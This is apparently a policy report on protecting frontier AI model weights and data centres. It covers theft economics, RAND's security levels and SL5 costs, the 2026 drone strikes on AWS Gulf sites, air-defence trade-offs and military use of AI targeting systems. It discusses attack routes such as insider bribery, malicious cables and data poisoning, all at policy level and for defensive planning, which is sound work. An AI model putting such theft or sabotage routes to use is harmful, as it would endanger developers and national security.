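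As a simplification, suppose a stolen model's value at any moment is proportional to its lead over the rival's own best model, and the rival catches up at a steady rate. A longer lead then gives the rival a larger advantage for a longer time, so the total value rises with the square of the lead. In the table, 100 is the value of stealing a model with a seven-month lead on the day its developer finishes it.

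| Lead when finished | Value if stolen at once | Value if stolen three months later | Best extra spending on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33 | 2 | $0.24 billion |
| 7 months | 100 | 33 | $0.62 billion |
| 14 months | 400 | 247 | $1.48 billion |

The last column uses the earlier example of an AI company that would lose $10 billion if a rival stole its best model. It assumes that this loss is for a seven-month lead and is proportional to the value of a model stolen at once. Doubling the lead to 14 months then more than doubles the amount worth spending.

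Delaying a theft also reduces its value to the thief. If the lead is seven months, keeping the thief out for the first three removes two-thirds of that value. This is a strong argument for concentrating protection on new or unreleased models, and for moving guards and specialists to the next model as each one ages.

The calculation has two important exceptions. First, some harm takes very little time. A thief with a model like Claude Mythos Preview could search for flaws in widely used software during the first week and exploit them long after the model was out of date. Second, a rival with lasting access to a developer's network could steal every new model soon after the developer finished it, and so never be more than a few weeks behind. Finding and removing intruders may therefore be worth far more than preventing any single theft.

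### Is a lead decisive?

Some people think even the 14-month row greatly understates the stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligent AI could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The argument depends on AI systems doing most AI research, because the country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, and a small lead could grow instead of shrinking.

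On this view, stealing the weights would give a rival the automated researchers as well as the model. The leading country should therefore spend heavily on protecting both weights and methods, accept some delay in return, and start early, because vetting staff and building secure facilities can take years. The weak point of this view is that China's lag has so far shown no clear sign of growing, even though AI already does some of the leading developers' research.

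Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that no lead lasts. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and concludes that countries should not give up lasting safety for a temporary advantage. The article argues against the claim that governments must deregulate AI to win a race, not against spending on security. Applied to security, the same reasoning suggests spending less on protecting secrets that will soon lose their value, and more on protection that stays useful whoever is ahead, such as preventing tampering with models in use.

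The shrinking percentage gap is weaker evidence than it seems. If two models score 90 and 81 per cent on a test, and a year later they score 99 and 97, the gap has narrowed partly because the higher-scoring model had little room left to improve. Two models can also score almost equally on one test but far apart on a harder task, such as the simulated network attack. More importantly, a country whose models each lead only briefly can still stay ahead, as the United States has since 2023.

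The value of American secrecy also depends on why leads are short. Secrecy gains little time if Chinese developers catch up mainly through their own research, but better security would lengthen leads if they catch up mainly through distillation and leaks. Abiri's figures don't distinguish between these explanations, so a government deciding how much to spend on secrecy should try to find out how much of K3's performance came from Claude.

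The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a different answer in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He found that in past industrial revolutions, the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, were those that spread them throughout their economies. These were not always the countries that made the most important inventions. The United States overtook Britain partly because it trained many engineers who could put new machinery to use, even though Germany led in much of the science.

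If AI follows this pattern, a rival that steals the best model gains little unless its companies and workers can use it well. Governments should then spend less on guarding weights and more on keeping the AI in hospitals, banks and factories reliable enough for people to trust. They should also be wary of security checks that delay adoption for months. But Ding's cases unfolded over decades, and a model that finds flaws in an enemy's air defence software could matter within days, so the argument is stronger for ordinary business AI than for the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

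Ding's view also makes distillation look more important, because a slightly worse model can spread further if it is much cheaper. ABC News reports that K3 is already gaining users in the United States. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". He may be right about which country has the best model, since a copy made from another model's answers is usually worse than the original. But if wide adoption matters most, cutting the price of American models could do more to counter distillation than securing their weights further.

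## What would it cost to protect frontier AI from the most capable intelligence services?

Stopping a determined intelligence service is far more burdensome than stopping criminals, and much of the burden is delay and slower research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) supplied the framework that developers and officials now use to discuss the problem. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from familiar methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, to ones that need little or no hacking, such as bribing an employee, placing a spy among job applicants or breaking in with weapons.

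Blocking one of these routes leaves the others open. A laboratory with perfectly secure software can still lose its model if a visitor plugs in a malicious cable. RAND found one on sale for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources. Experts then estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond all but the top two classes, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them. Each of RAND's five security levels (SLs) is the protection needed against one of these classes.

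| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside tests of the defences |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
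| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material |

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, two layers would leave a 25 per cent chance of success, four would leave 6 per cent and eight would leave 0.4 per cent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, and one corrupt administrator who controls several of them could defeat them all.

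The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would be enough to protect model weights. The later RAND report on algorithmic insights defines five parallel levels for protecting methods.

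### How secure are the leading developers now?

Developers don't publish enough for outsiders to check their security, so most assessments are estimates. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, guessed in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

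The same article describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company began a limited release of the model. Using a model without permission is much less serious than having its weights. But if these users could get in through a contractor, an intelligence service probably could too.

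Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, and lists security first. The think tank IAPS consulted 21 security experts and concludes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes another report that reached a similar conclusion about both data centres and laboratories.

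### What SL5 would require

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force has since tried to work out what reaching SL5 would take, and released a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with up to $1 billion, years to work and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. It concentrates on measures that a company can't add quickly.

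**Buildings.** The network that holds the most sensitive models would have no connection to the internet. Every room with access to it would meet a standard based on the one for US intelligence facilities, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, almost no windows, and shielding to stop radio signals from leaking. Visitors would pass through two interlocking doors. Adding these features to a finished building could mean tearing much of it apart.

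The weights would sit in smaller enclaves inside this network, behind hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the outgoing link carries one megabit per second. A thief would need about 185 days to copy the weights, yet the link could still carry some 20,000 words of answers every second. A service with a hundred times as much traffic would need a link a hundred times faster, and a thief could copy the weights through it in under two days. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would severely hamper legitimate use without stopping theft.

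**Hardware.** AI chips would have to protect a model even if an intruder controlled the computer around them or opened the chip's casing. The general technique, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the hardware. Today's products do only some of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial chipmakers don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while chipmakers are still designing the chips.

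The draft divides employees into five tiers. Only the top tier could enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of its members would have to be present at all times. The company would interview their references and closely monitor their use of sensitive systems. It would need years to build a large enough group.

The target of 2028 or 2029 comes from a forecast about AI research. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating its research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Stolen weights would then give a rival automated researchers, as Aschenbrenner warned, and sabotage would become more tempting. Thiergart argues that if two countries were nearly level, losing even weeks to sabotage might make one of them lose the race permanently, so SL5 could be worth having even against a rival that has no need to steal weights. The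 date could easily be too late, since AI already does part of the leading developers' research.

Some of the work probably requires government help. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can catch spies sent by a capable state, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Government hackers could also test the defences with techniques that commercial testers don't have. No known method, at any price, can detect every piece of poisoned data before it enters the network. The draft tells companies to isolate and screen incoming data and to fund research, but acknowledges that the best current methods don't stop sophisticated attackers.

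The outlook is better for models that have finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that proven technology is already sufficient to build SL5 facilities for running such models. The design includes devices that physically restrict data to one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as specified. The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer could not easily use one for daily research or for serving millions of customers.

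### Why a buyer can't yet order a secure data centre

A government that wanted to require strong protection would need a standard to put in the contract. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It finds six gaps:

- Ordinary defences inspect traffic entering and leaving a site, while most traffic in a training cluster flows between the chips inside it, where there may be nowhere to inspect it.
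- The systems that restart, update and manage the machines can spread one break-in across the whole cluster.
- The specialised hardware and its built-in software come from a few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand changes.
- Training runs save regular snapshots, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. Each is a portable copy of the model, and existing standards don't protect them well enough.
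- Monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and shutting down a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
- Outside classified sites, standards rarely deal with the signals that equipment gives off, which a nearby spy may be able to read.

The foundation recommends adapting established standards instead of starting again, and the SL5 draft does this with NIST's main catalogue of security controls. In July, NIST published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to other work. Those areas include some of the slowest things to change, so companies that wait for official guidance may build their facilities before it arrives.

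### The price of the buildings and the price of delay

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, proposes that the US government build full-scale SL5 data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars, comparable to the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for its AI arsenal.

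This estimate covers whole data centres and doesn't separate out the cost of security, so it greatly overstates that cost if the government would have bought the computing power anyway. If a facility would cost $25 billion with ordinary protection and $30 billion at SL5, the added security costs $5 billion. That is still five times the budget of the attack in the SL5 draft, so the defence would fail Nitze's cost-exchange test against a single attack. Failing the test is less worrying here than it is for drones, because even the most capable states can mount only a handful of such operations.

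Delay may cost as much as construction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, more than 5 per cent of its lifetime value of about $10 billion. The last column below shows the study's figures multiplied by ten, as a rough guide to the cost for a one-gigawatt site.

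| Delay | Loss at 100 megawatts | Rough loss at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| 12 months | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.8 billion |

The smaller site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $1.2 billion over six months. The owner would lose much less than this because it would still earn most of the money later.

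Multiplying by ten is crude. A large site usually opens in stages, and security work on one building need not delay the rest. The model may also understate the cost of delay, because it bases a site's value on the computing it sells, whereas a developer that trains a model six months late may lose customers to a competitor for years. However, American projects take about 24 months on average from approval to first operation, much of it spent waiting for power, and security work that finishes during that wait causes no delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the trends in their model more than any single figure.

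In the earlier example of a stolen model, the theft would cost the country $30 billion, so a six-month delay costing $3.5 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 12 percentage points. The company would lose only $10 billion, so it would need a reduction of 35 points. Because the initial risk was 30 per cent, it would refuse the delay even if the delay removed the risk completely.

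### Slower research and scarcer staff

The running costs are harder to estimate because they come from researchers' lost time. At SL5, staff could not write and test code interactively in the enclaves that hold the weights. They would have to submit it for testing and approval first. The draft allows faster experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. However, the limits on moving data might rule out training one model across several distant sites.

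Thiergart said in 2025 that compartmentalising work as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that American security clearances take too long for the industry. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. A rule that only cleared citizens could work on frontier models might therefore keep out some spies, but also many of the people who build the models.

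If security slowed research by 10 per cent, a developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. A 30 per cent slowdown would take 3.6 months a year, and the developer could lose a seven-month lead in about two years. The loss would be smaller if the rival had been catching up by stealing, because better security would slow the rival too. Nobody has published a good measurement of the slowdown, and RAND's experts differed widely in their estimates of what the strictest measures would cost.

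### Can a country buy the option and wait?

Nevo proposes preparing for SL5 without imposing it yet. The government would fund the research, work with chipmakers, develop better staff screening and build small pilot facilities. Companies would keep working as they do now until a model became important enough to justify full protection. Preparation would cost money but wouldn't slow anyone's research, so the country would avoid the greatest burdens of SL5 unless it needed the protection.

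As a hypothetical example, suppose preparing for SL5 costs $5 billion and using it costs another $10 billion, including the cost of delay. Suppose also that there is a one-in-three chance that a model will appear for which SL5 would prevent $60 billion of expected loss.

| Policy | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Prepare and deploy now | $5 billion |
| Prepare, then deploy if needed, always in time | $11.7 billion |
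| Prepare, then deploy if needed, in time only half the time | $3.3 billion |

With these figures, waiting is better than deploying now if the warning would come early enough at least 60 per cent of the time.

Companies would have to decide on SL5 quite early. The SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Suppose a new model has a seven-month lead and its value to a thief falls as the previous chapter's table assumed. If the company decides on the day it finishes the model, only 2 per cent of that value will be left when the protection is in place. Deciding three months earlier would protect about a third of the value, and deciding six months earlier would protect all of it. The company would therefore have to act on a forecast of what a half-trained model will be able to do.

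Developers sometimes discover only after training that a model has an important ability. Nevo suggests that the pilot facilities could then serve as emergency shelters, and this is probably the best answer to the problem of timing. Moving a finished model into a working facility should be much quicker than converting a company's whole network. But the facility would not help if an intruder had copied the weights during training, and the company would have to delete every copy left outside it.

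Competition could also prevent a company from using the option. Each developer would have a reason to wait for the others, since the first to use it would slow down alone. Nevo's plan leaves open whether adoption would be voluntary. It would be much stronger if the government and the companies agreed in advance on a trigger, such as a score on a test of automated research, that would oblige a company to act. As the plan stands, the case for buying the option is good, but a government that buys it shouldn't count on six months' notice.

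### Who should pay?

Companies have enough money to pay for this protection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and 1 per cent of that would be $6.7 billion. But companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm to others than on protecting themselves. In Nevo's example, a rival plants a backdoor for use in a war, which doesn't reduce the company's peacetime profits.

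Competition makes this worse. In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include SL4 and cover threats from insiders as senior as a chief executive. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic recommends more for everyone than it firmly commits to doing itself. The gap is easier to understand if being the only company at SL4 would mean falling behind competitors.

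A subsidy would cover a company's bills but might not make up for lost time. A rule that applied to every American developer would address the domestic race by slowing them all down together, but it would not bind developers in China. It would also need inspectors. Another RAND report studied security rules in industries including nuclear power and chemicals, and found that such regimes need capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks, and enforcement. The requirements for SL5 are still a first draft.

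Governments can also reward companies for better security by saving them time. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given security level. On the Carnegie figures, a permit that arrived six months sooner would be worth about $353 million to a 100-megawatt site, which would offset a six-month delay for security. Faster permits cost taxpayers little, provided officials don't waive rules that protect the neighbours.

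It would be reasonable for companies to pay for protection up to SL3, which mostly guards their own trade secrets against criminals and disloyal staff. Above that level, more of the benefit goes to the country as a whole, so the government should require the protection for the few models that need it and supply what only a state has, such as intelligence about foreign spies.

The White House has ordered some of this help. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days from June 2026 to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence, practising attacks together, helping to vet staff and carrying out research that companies can't do alone. The directive also mentions protecting data centres and giving AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. A separate section calls for a roadmap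 that includes high-security computing facilities, if Congress provides the money.

The list matches the needs in the SL5 draft fairly well, so the partnerships could make SL5 possible. But the section doesn't require any company to adopt it, because "willing" means that a company can decline, and those that accept don't have to meet a minimum level of security.

### Which measures did experts rank highest?

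The expert rankings by Gekker and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of possible measures. Fourteen workshop participants from industry, government and civil society scored each measure's importance, and seven other experts rated how hard it would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance, difficulty and how much others were already doing, so it doesn't measure security per dollar.

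| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter attacks on AI | Public collection of tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents | Specifications for the most demanding security tests |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI might attack its own host systems |
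| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information on threats and incidents |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-resistant hardware for weights | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Shared vocabulary |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government-backed background checks |

Most of the cost-effective measures are documents, plans and agreements. They score well partly because they are easy, and they would help many organisations, but a company could have them all in place and a hostile intelligence service could still steal its model. SL5 includes background checks, which the experts also considered cost-effective, and secure hardware, which they did not.

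Only seven people rated difficulty, so one changed opinion could reorder the list. Irregular also has a commercial interest in the security testing that ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and another of the study's authors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The authors wrote up the recommendations, and Irregular's staff helped design the method, but the outside experts' scores determined the ranking. RAND told the study's independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias.

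The cost-effectiveness score also leaves out how long each measure takes. A government could publish a guide within a few months of deciding to, but secure chips take years to design. A planner who worked down the list by score might order the chips too late to have them by 2028.

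## Can AI data centres be defended against drones and missiles?

SL5 would keep most spies away from a model's weights, but a rival that only wants to switch the model off can attack the building. Iran attacked Amazon data centres in 2026, and some of the data is permanently lost.

### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February 2026. On the afternoon of 1 March, drones hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, and started a fire. According to AWS, firefighters cut power to the building and its generators while they put the fire out. About 17 hours later, on 2 March local time, a second UAE site and one in Bahrain lost power. Most accounts date all three incidents to 1 March, possibly because it was still 1 March in Seattle, where Amazon is based.

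Drones hit both UAE sites directly and landed close to the one in Bahrain. They damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the repair time.

| Date | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery would take several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Data stored only in Bahrain, or only at one of the UAE sites, was beyond recovery |

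In mid-November, more than eight months after the strikes, AWS's log still listed both countries' services as disrupted.

Bahrain suffered repeated attacks. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) describes another disruption in late March. In April, AWS lost the whole Bahrain region after damage at a second location. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS's log contains no record of a missile strike. The region had already been offline for about three months, so customers would not have noticed a strike.

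The National (2026) reported that the outages interrupted apps or phone lines at several of the UAE's largest banks. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026) also reported disruption at two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app. Many services recovered within days by moving to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States or Asia. Careem did so overnight, while the news site EnterpriseAM had to restore missing data by hand from its own computers. But MongoDB, which runs databases for other businesses, reported on its status page, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that its Bahrain databases could not be moved or restored.

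Amazon waived its March charges in the two regions, which cost it an estimated $150 million, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* (2026). At that rate, it would have given up almost $1.3 billion by mid-November. The actual loss is probably smaller because many customers moved to other Amazon regions and paid there.

These were general cloud sites rather than clusters for training frontier models. But the disrupted services included Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which helps them build their own.

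Accounts of Iran's motive differ. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard attacked the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), the stated aim was to find out whether the sites hosted such work. If so, Iran attacked without being sure, and a company can't make its data centres safe just by turning away military customers. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it, so the harm to banks and shops is much better documented than any harm to American forces.

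### Why these sites are hard to protect

A large data centre is hard to hide, and Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. Sites also rely on power and water from outside the fence, so damage to a substation or pumping station could shut down a well-defended building. The American Security Project reports that the largest sites draw up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from small utilities.

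*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between states as a contest over inputs such as chips, electricity, water and skilled staff. Each state tries to increase its own supply and can attack its rival's. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it can't show which input to defend first, but it does suggest a sensible test: how long each would take to replace. A spare electrical transformer may therefore be more useful than another guard.

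Amazon's usual protection against failure was also inadequate. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power, and its main storage service can survive the loss of any one zone. The service kept working after the first UAE strike, but failed for many customers when a second of the region's three zones went down.

This design works best against accidents. If each of three zones independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week, at least two would fail in the same week about once in 65 years. But an enemy who wants to shut down the region can attack two zones at once. In *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, Christian (2026) also blames the simultaneous damage for the failure of standard cloud backup arrangements.

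### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced or underground halls | Protects servers and stored data | Cooling and power equipment usually stays exposed |
| Jamming | Misdirects drones that rely on radio or satellite signals | Does little against weapons that can steer without them |
| Air defence | Covers the whole site | Uses expensive and scarce interceptors |
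| Spare capacity elsewhere | Keeps services running | Ties up chips that are in short supply |
| Backups and practised moves | Saves data and speeds recovery | Needs spare capacity at the other end |

Brookings warns that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defence are all costly and may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying the servers could mean that an attack causes a temporary outage rather than a permanent loss of data. But the data centre would still need cooling equipment connected to the open air, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat.

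Backups are probably the best value, at least for data. AWS reports that most customers restored their operations elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. But some countries require certain data to stay within their borders, which rules out a copy abroad. Governments could allow an encrypted backup in an allied country, and should settle the terms in peacetime.

Each distant copy of an AI model's weights makes it less likely that a missile will destroy the model, but gives spies another place to steal it from. Instead of spreading working copies around the world, a developer could keep one encrypted backup in a vault that meets the same security level as the original site.

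Spare computing capacity costs much more than backup copies of data. Full duplication, which the American Security Project describes as the standard for a completely fault-tolerant site, doubles the equipment needed. Sharing spare capacity among sites is cheaper. If five equal sites each kept a fifth of their capacity free, any four could do the work of all five, and the spare capacity would add 25 per cent to the cost of equipment instead of 100 per cent. If an enemy disabled two sites, the other three could still do three-quarters of the work.

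The sites could use their spare capacity for research that can stop at short notice. A government would also need to agree in advance who gets that capacity in an emergency, because data centre space is scarce. The American Security Project estimates that only about 1 per cent is available. After the first strike in the UAE, extra demand at the undamaged sites made customers wait longer than usual for new machines.

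The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in American AI infrastructure by 2030 would take at least $500 billion for more computing capacity and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. The $2 billion looks far too low if it is meant to include air defence, and the only source cited for it is a general guide to data centre costs.

### The price of stopping a raid

Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon plans to spend $6 billion on a new data centre campus in Louisiana. Suppose an enemy sends 100 drones at a similar campus within its range, and that each drone costs $35,000 and each Patriot-type interceptor missile costs $4 million. Both prices are round assumptions, and the example leaves out the cost of radars and launchers.

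| Defence | Defender's cost | Multiple of the attacker's $3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| One missile for each drone | $400 million | 114 |
| Cheap interceptors stop 80 drones, missiles stop 20 | $82 million | 23 |
| Cheap interceptors stop all 100 | $2 million | 0.6 |

The cheap interceptors are small drones that cost $20,000 each, and the defender launches one at every attacking drone. They reduce the defender's bill by almost 80 per cent even if a fifth of the attackers get past them and have to be shot down with $4 million missiles. But the cost-exchange ratio favours the defender only if the interceptors stop every drone, because a single missile costs more than the whole raid.

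Firing air-defence missiles at a raid would still be worthwhile if the raid would otherwise destroy more than 7 per cent of the campus's value, but stopping fifteen such raids with these missiles alone would cost as much as the campus. Cheap interceptors and jamming should therefore be the main defence against drones, with air-defence missiles reserved for cruise missiles, which the cheaper defences can't stop.

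### What a strike does to different kinds of work

A training run depends on thousands of chips in constant communication. If a strike disables enough of them, the whole run stops. A developer that copied a snapshot of the model to another site every six hours would lose at most six hours of progress. To resume training, however, it would need another cluster of similar size, and few exist. If finding or rebuilding one took six months, a developer with a seven-month lead over a rival would lose most of that lead.

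Research is easier to move because much of it is smaller experiments, which can be divided among several sites. The delay may be hard to see from outside, but it could put off the next model.

Inference for customers has nearly the opposite problem to training. A strike can cut off banks and hospitals within minutes, but a company can redirect their requests to any site with a copy of the model and enough spare chips. Brookings notes that companies like to place inference near users to speed up responses. For most uses the benefit is small, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while a chatbot may take several seconds to answer. Distance matters more for robots and voice calls, which may need a small local backup.

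Training doesn't need to be near users, so developers have little operational reason to do it within range of a hostile country's drones. They consider the Gulf mainly for money and electricity.

### Should companies build frontier AI in the Gulf?

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The largest planned UAE campus would use five gigawatts. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of it but had still not signed a lease by September 2026, Tom's Hardware reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. The developer Pure Data Centre Group has paused its investments in the Middle East, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

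The commercial case for building in the Gulf is strong. Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment from their sovereign wealth funds. American projects face waits for power and growing local opposition, and the American Security Project reports that about 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. The strategic case is that if American companies stay away, Gulf states may buy from Huawei, ZTE or Alibaba, which already work in the region, and China rather than the United States would gain influence.

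Brookings lists four risks of building abroad:

- **Theft and sabotage.** Spies or insiders could steal weights or tamper with models.
- **Foreign law.** The host government could compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates.
- **Dependence.** A host could use its control over the sites as leverage in a dispute, and moving them would be very expensive.
- **Physical attack.** A host can't guarantee a site's safety by signing an agreement.

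Brookings does not conclude that these risks rule out foreign sites, and it has not yet estimated how likely each risk is. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centres itself.

Opening a one-gigawatt site a year sooner is worth about $5.4 billion, on the Carnegie figures in the previous chapter. If a successful strike would cost the owner $30 billion in chips, buildings and lost business, then by a rough calculation the earlier start is worthwhile only if the chance of such a strike over the site's life is below 18 per cent. Cheaper power and subsidies would raise that limit. But Iran has already put a whole cloud region out of action in one war, so an owner would need good evidence to assume the chance is that low.

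The best compromise is probably to use Gulf sites mainly for inference, with enough capacity elsewhere to take over, and to keep frontier training out of range. The newest models should also stay out of the Gulf until their weights would be as safe there as in the United States. This would disappoint host countries that want to become centres of AI development, and some might turn to Chinese companies. But a Gulf state that uses American models through a local data centre would still have a reason to stay close to the United States.

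### Interceptors have to protect everything

Missile defence and AI security are budgeted separately, but an interceptor that protects a data centre serves both. Cutting missile defence to pay for AI security could therefore leave AI systems less secure. The shortage of missiles after the war with Iran increases that risk.

Suppose an enemy is about to attack both a port and a data centre, and a commander has only enough interceptors to protect one. If undefended, the port would suffer $5 billion of damage and the data centre $6 billion. The commander should defend the data centre and accept the $5 billion loss. Now suppose the owner had already paid for backups and spare capacity elsewhere, which reduced the data centre's possible loss to $4 billion. The commander should then defend the port, and the country would lose $4 billion instead of $5 billion. Spending up to $1 billion on the backups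 and spare capacity would therefore be worthwhile, even though the data centre ends up with no air defence.

Planners should therefore decide on backups and air defence together, site by site, and include interceptors in a site's cost before construction starts. In the earlier example, enough interceptors for one raid would add $400 million, or 7 per cent, to the cost of a $6 billion campus.

Nobody has settled who would pay to defend American data centres abroad. The American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned AI infrastructure in other countries, or who is liable if an attack disrupts it. A company may build in the Gulf assuming that American or local forces will protect its data centre, when those forces have assigned their interceptors to other sites. The company, the host country and the United States should agree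 on these responsibilities before construction starts, including which sites to protect first if interceptors run short.

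## How do AI systems for command and control become targets?

The armed forces that gain the most from AI also have the most to lose when it fails. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help them strike more than 1,000 targets. That was ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Within 38 days the total had passed 13,000, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

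Maven runs on software from the data company Palantir. It puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. During the campaign, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Such a model can answer questions about the data, look for patterns and suggest courses of action. Claude is only one part of a larger system (Defense One, 2026), so an attacker who can't reach it can try the video feeds or the networks instead.

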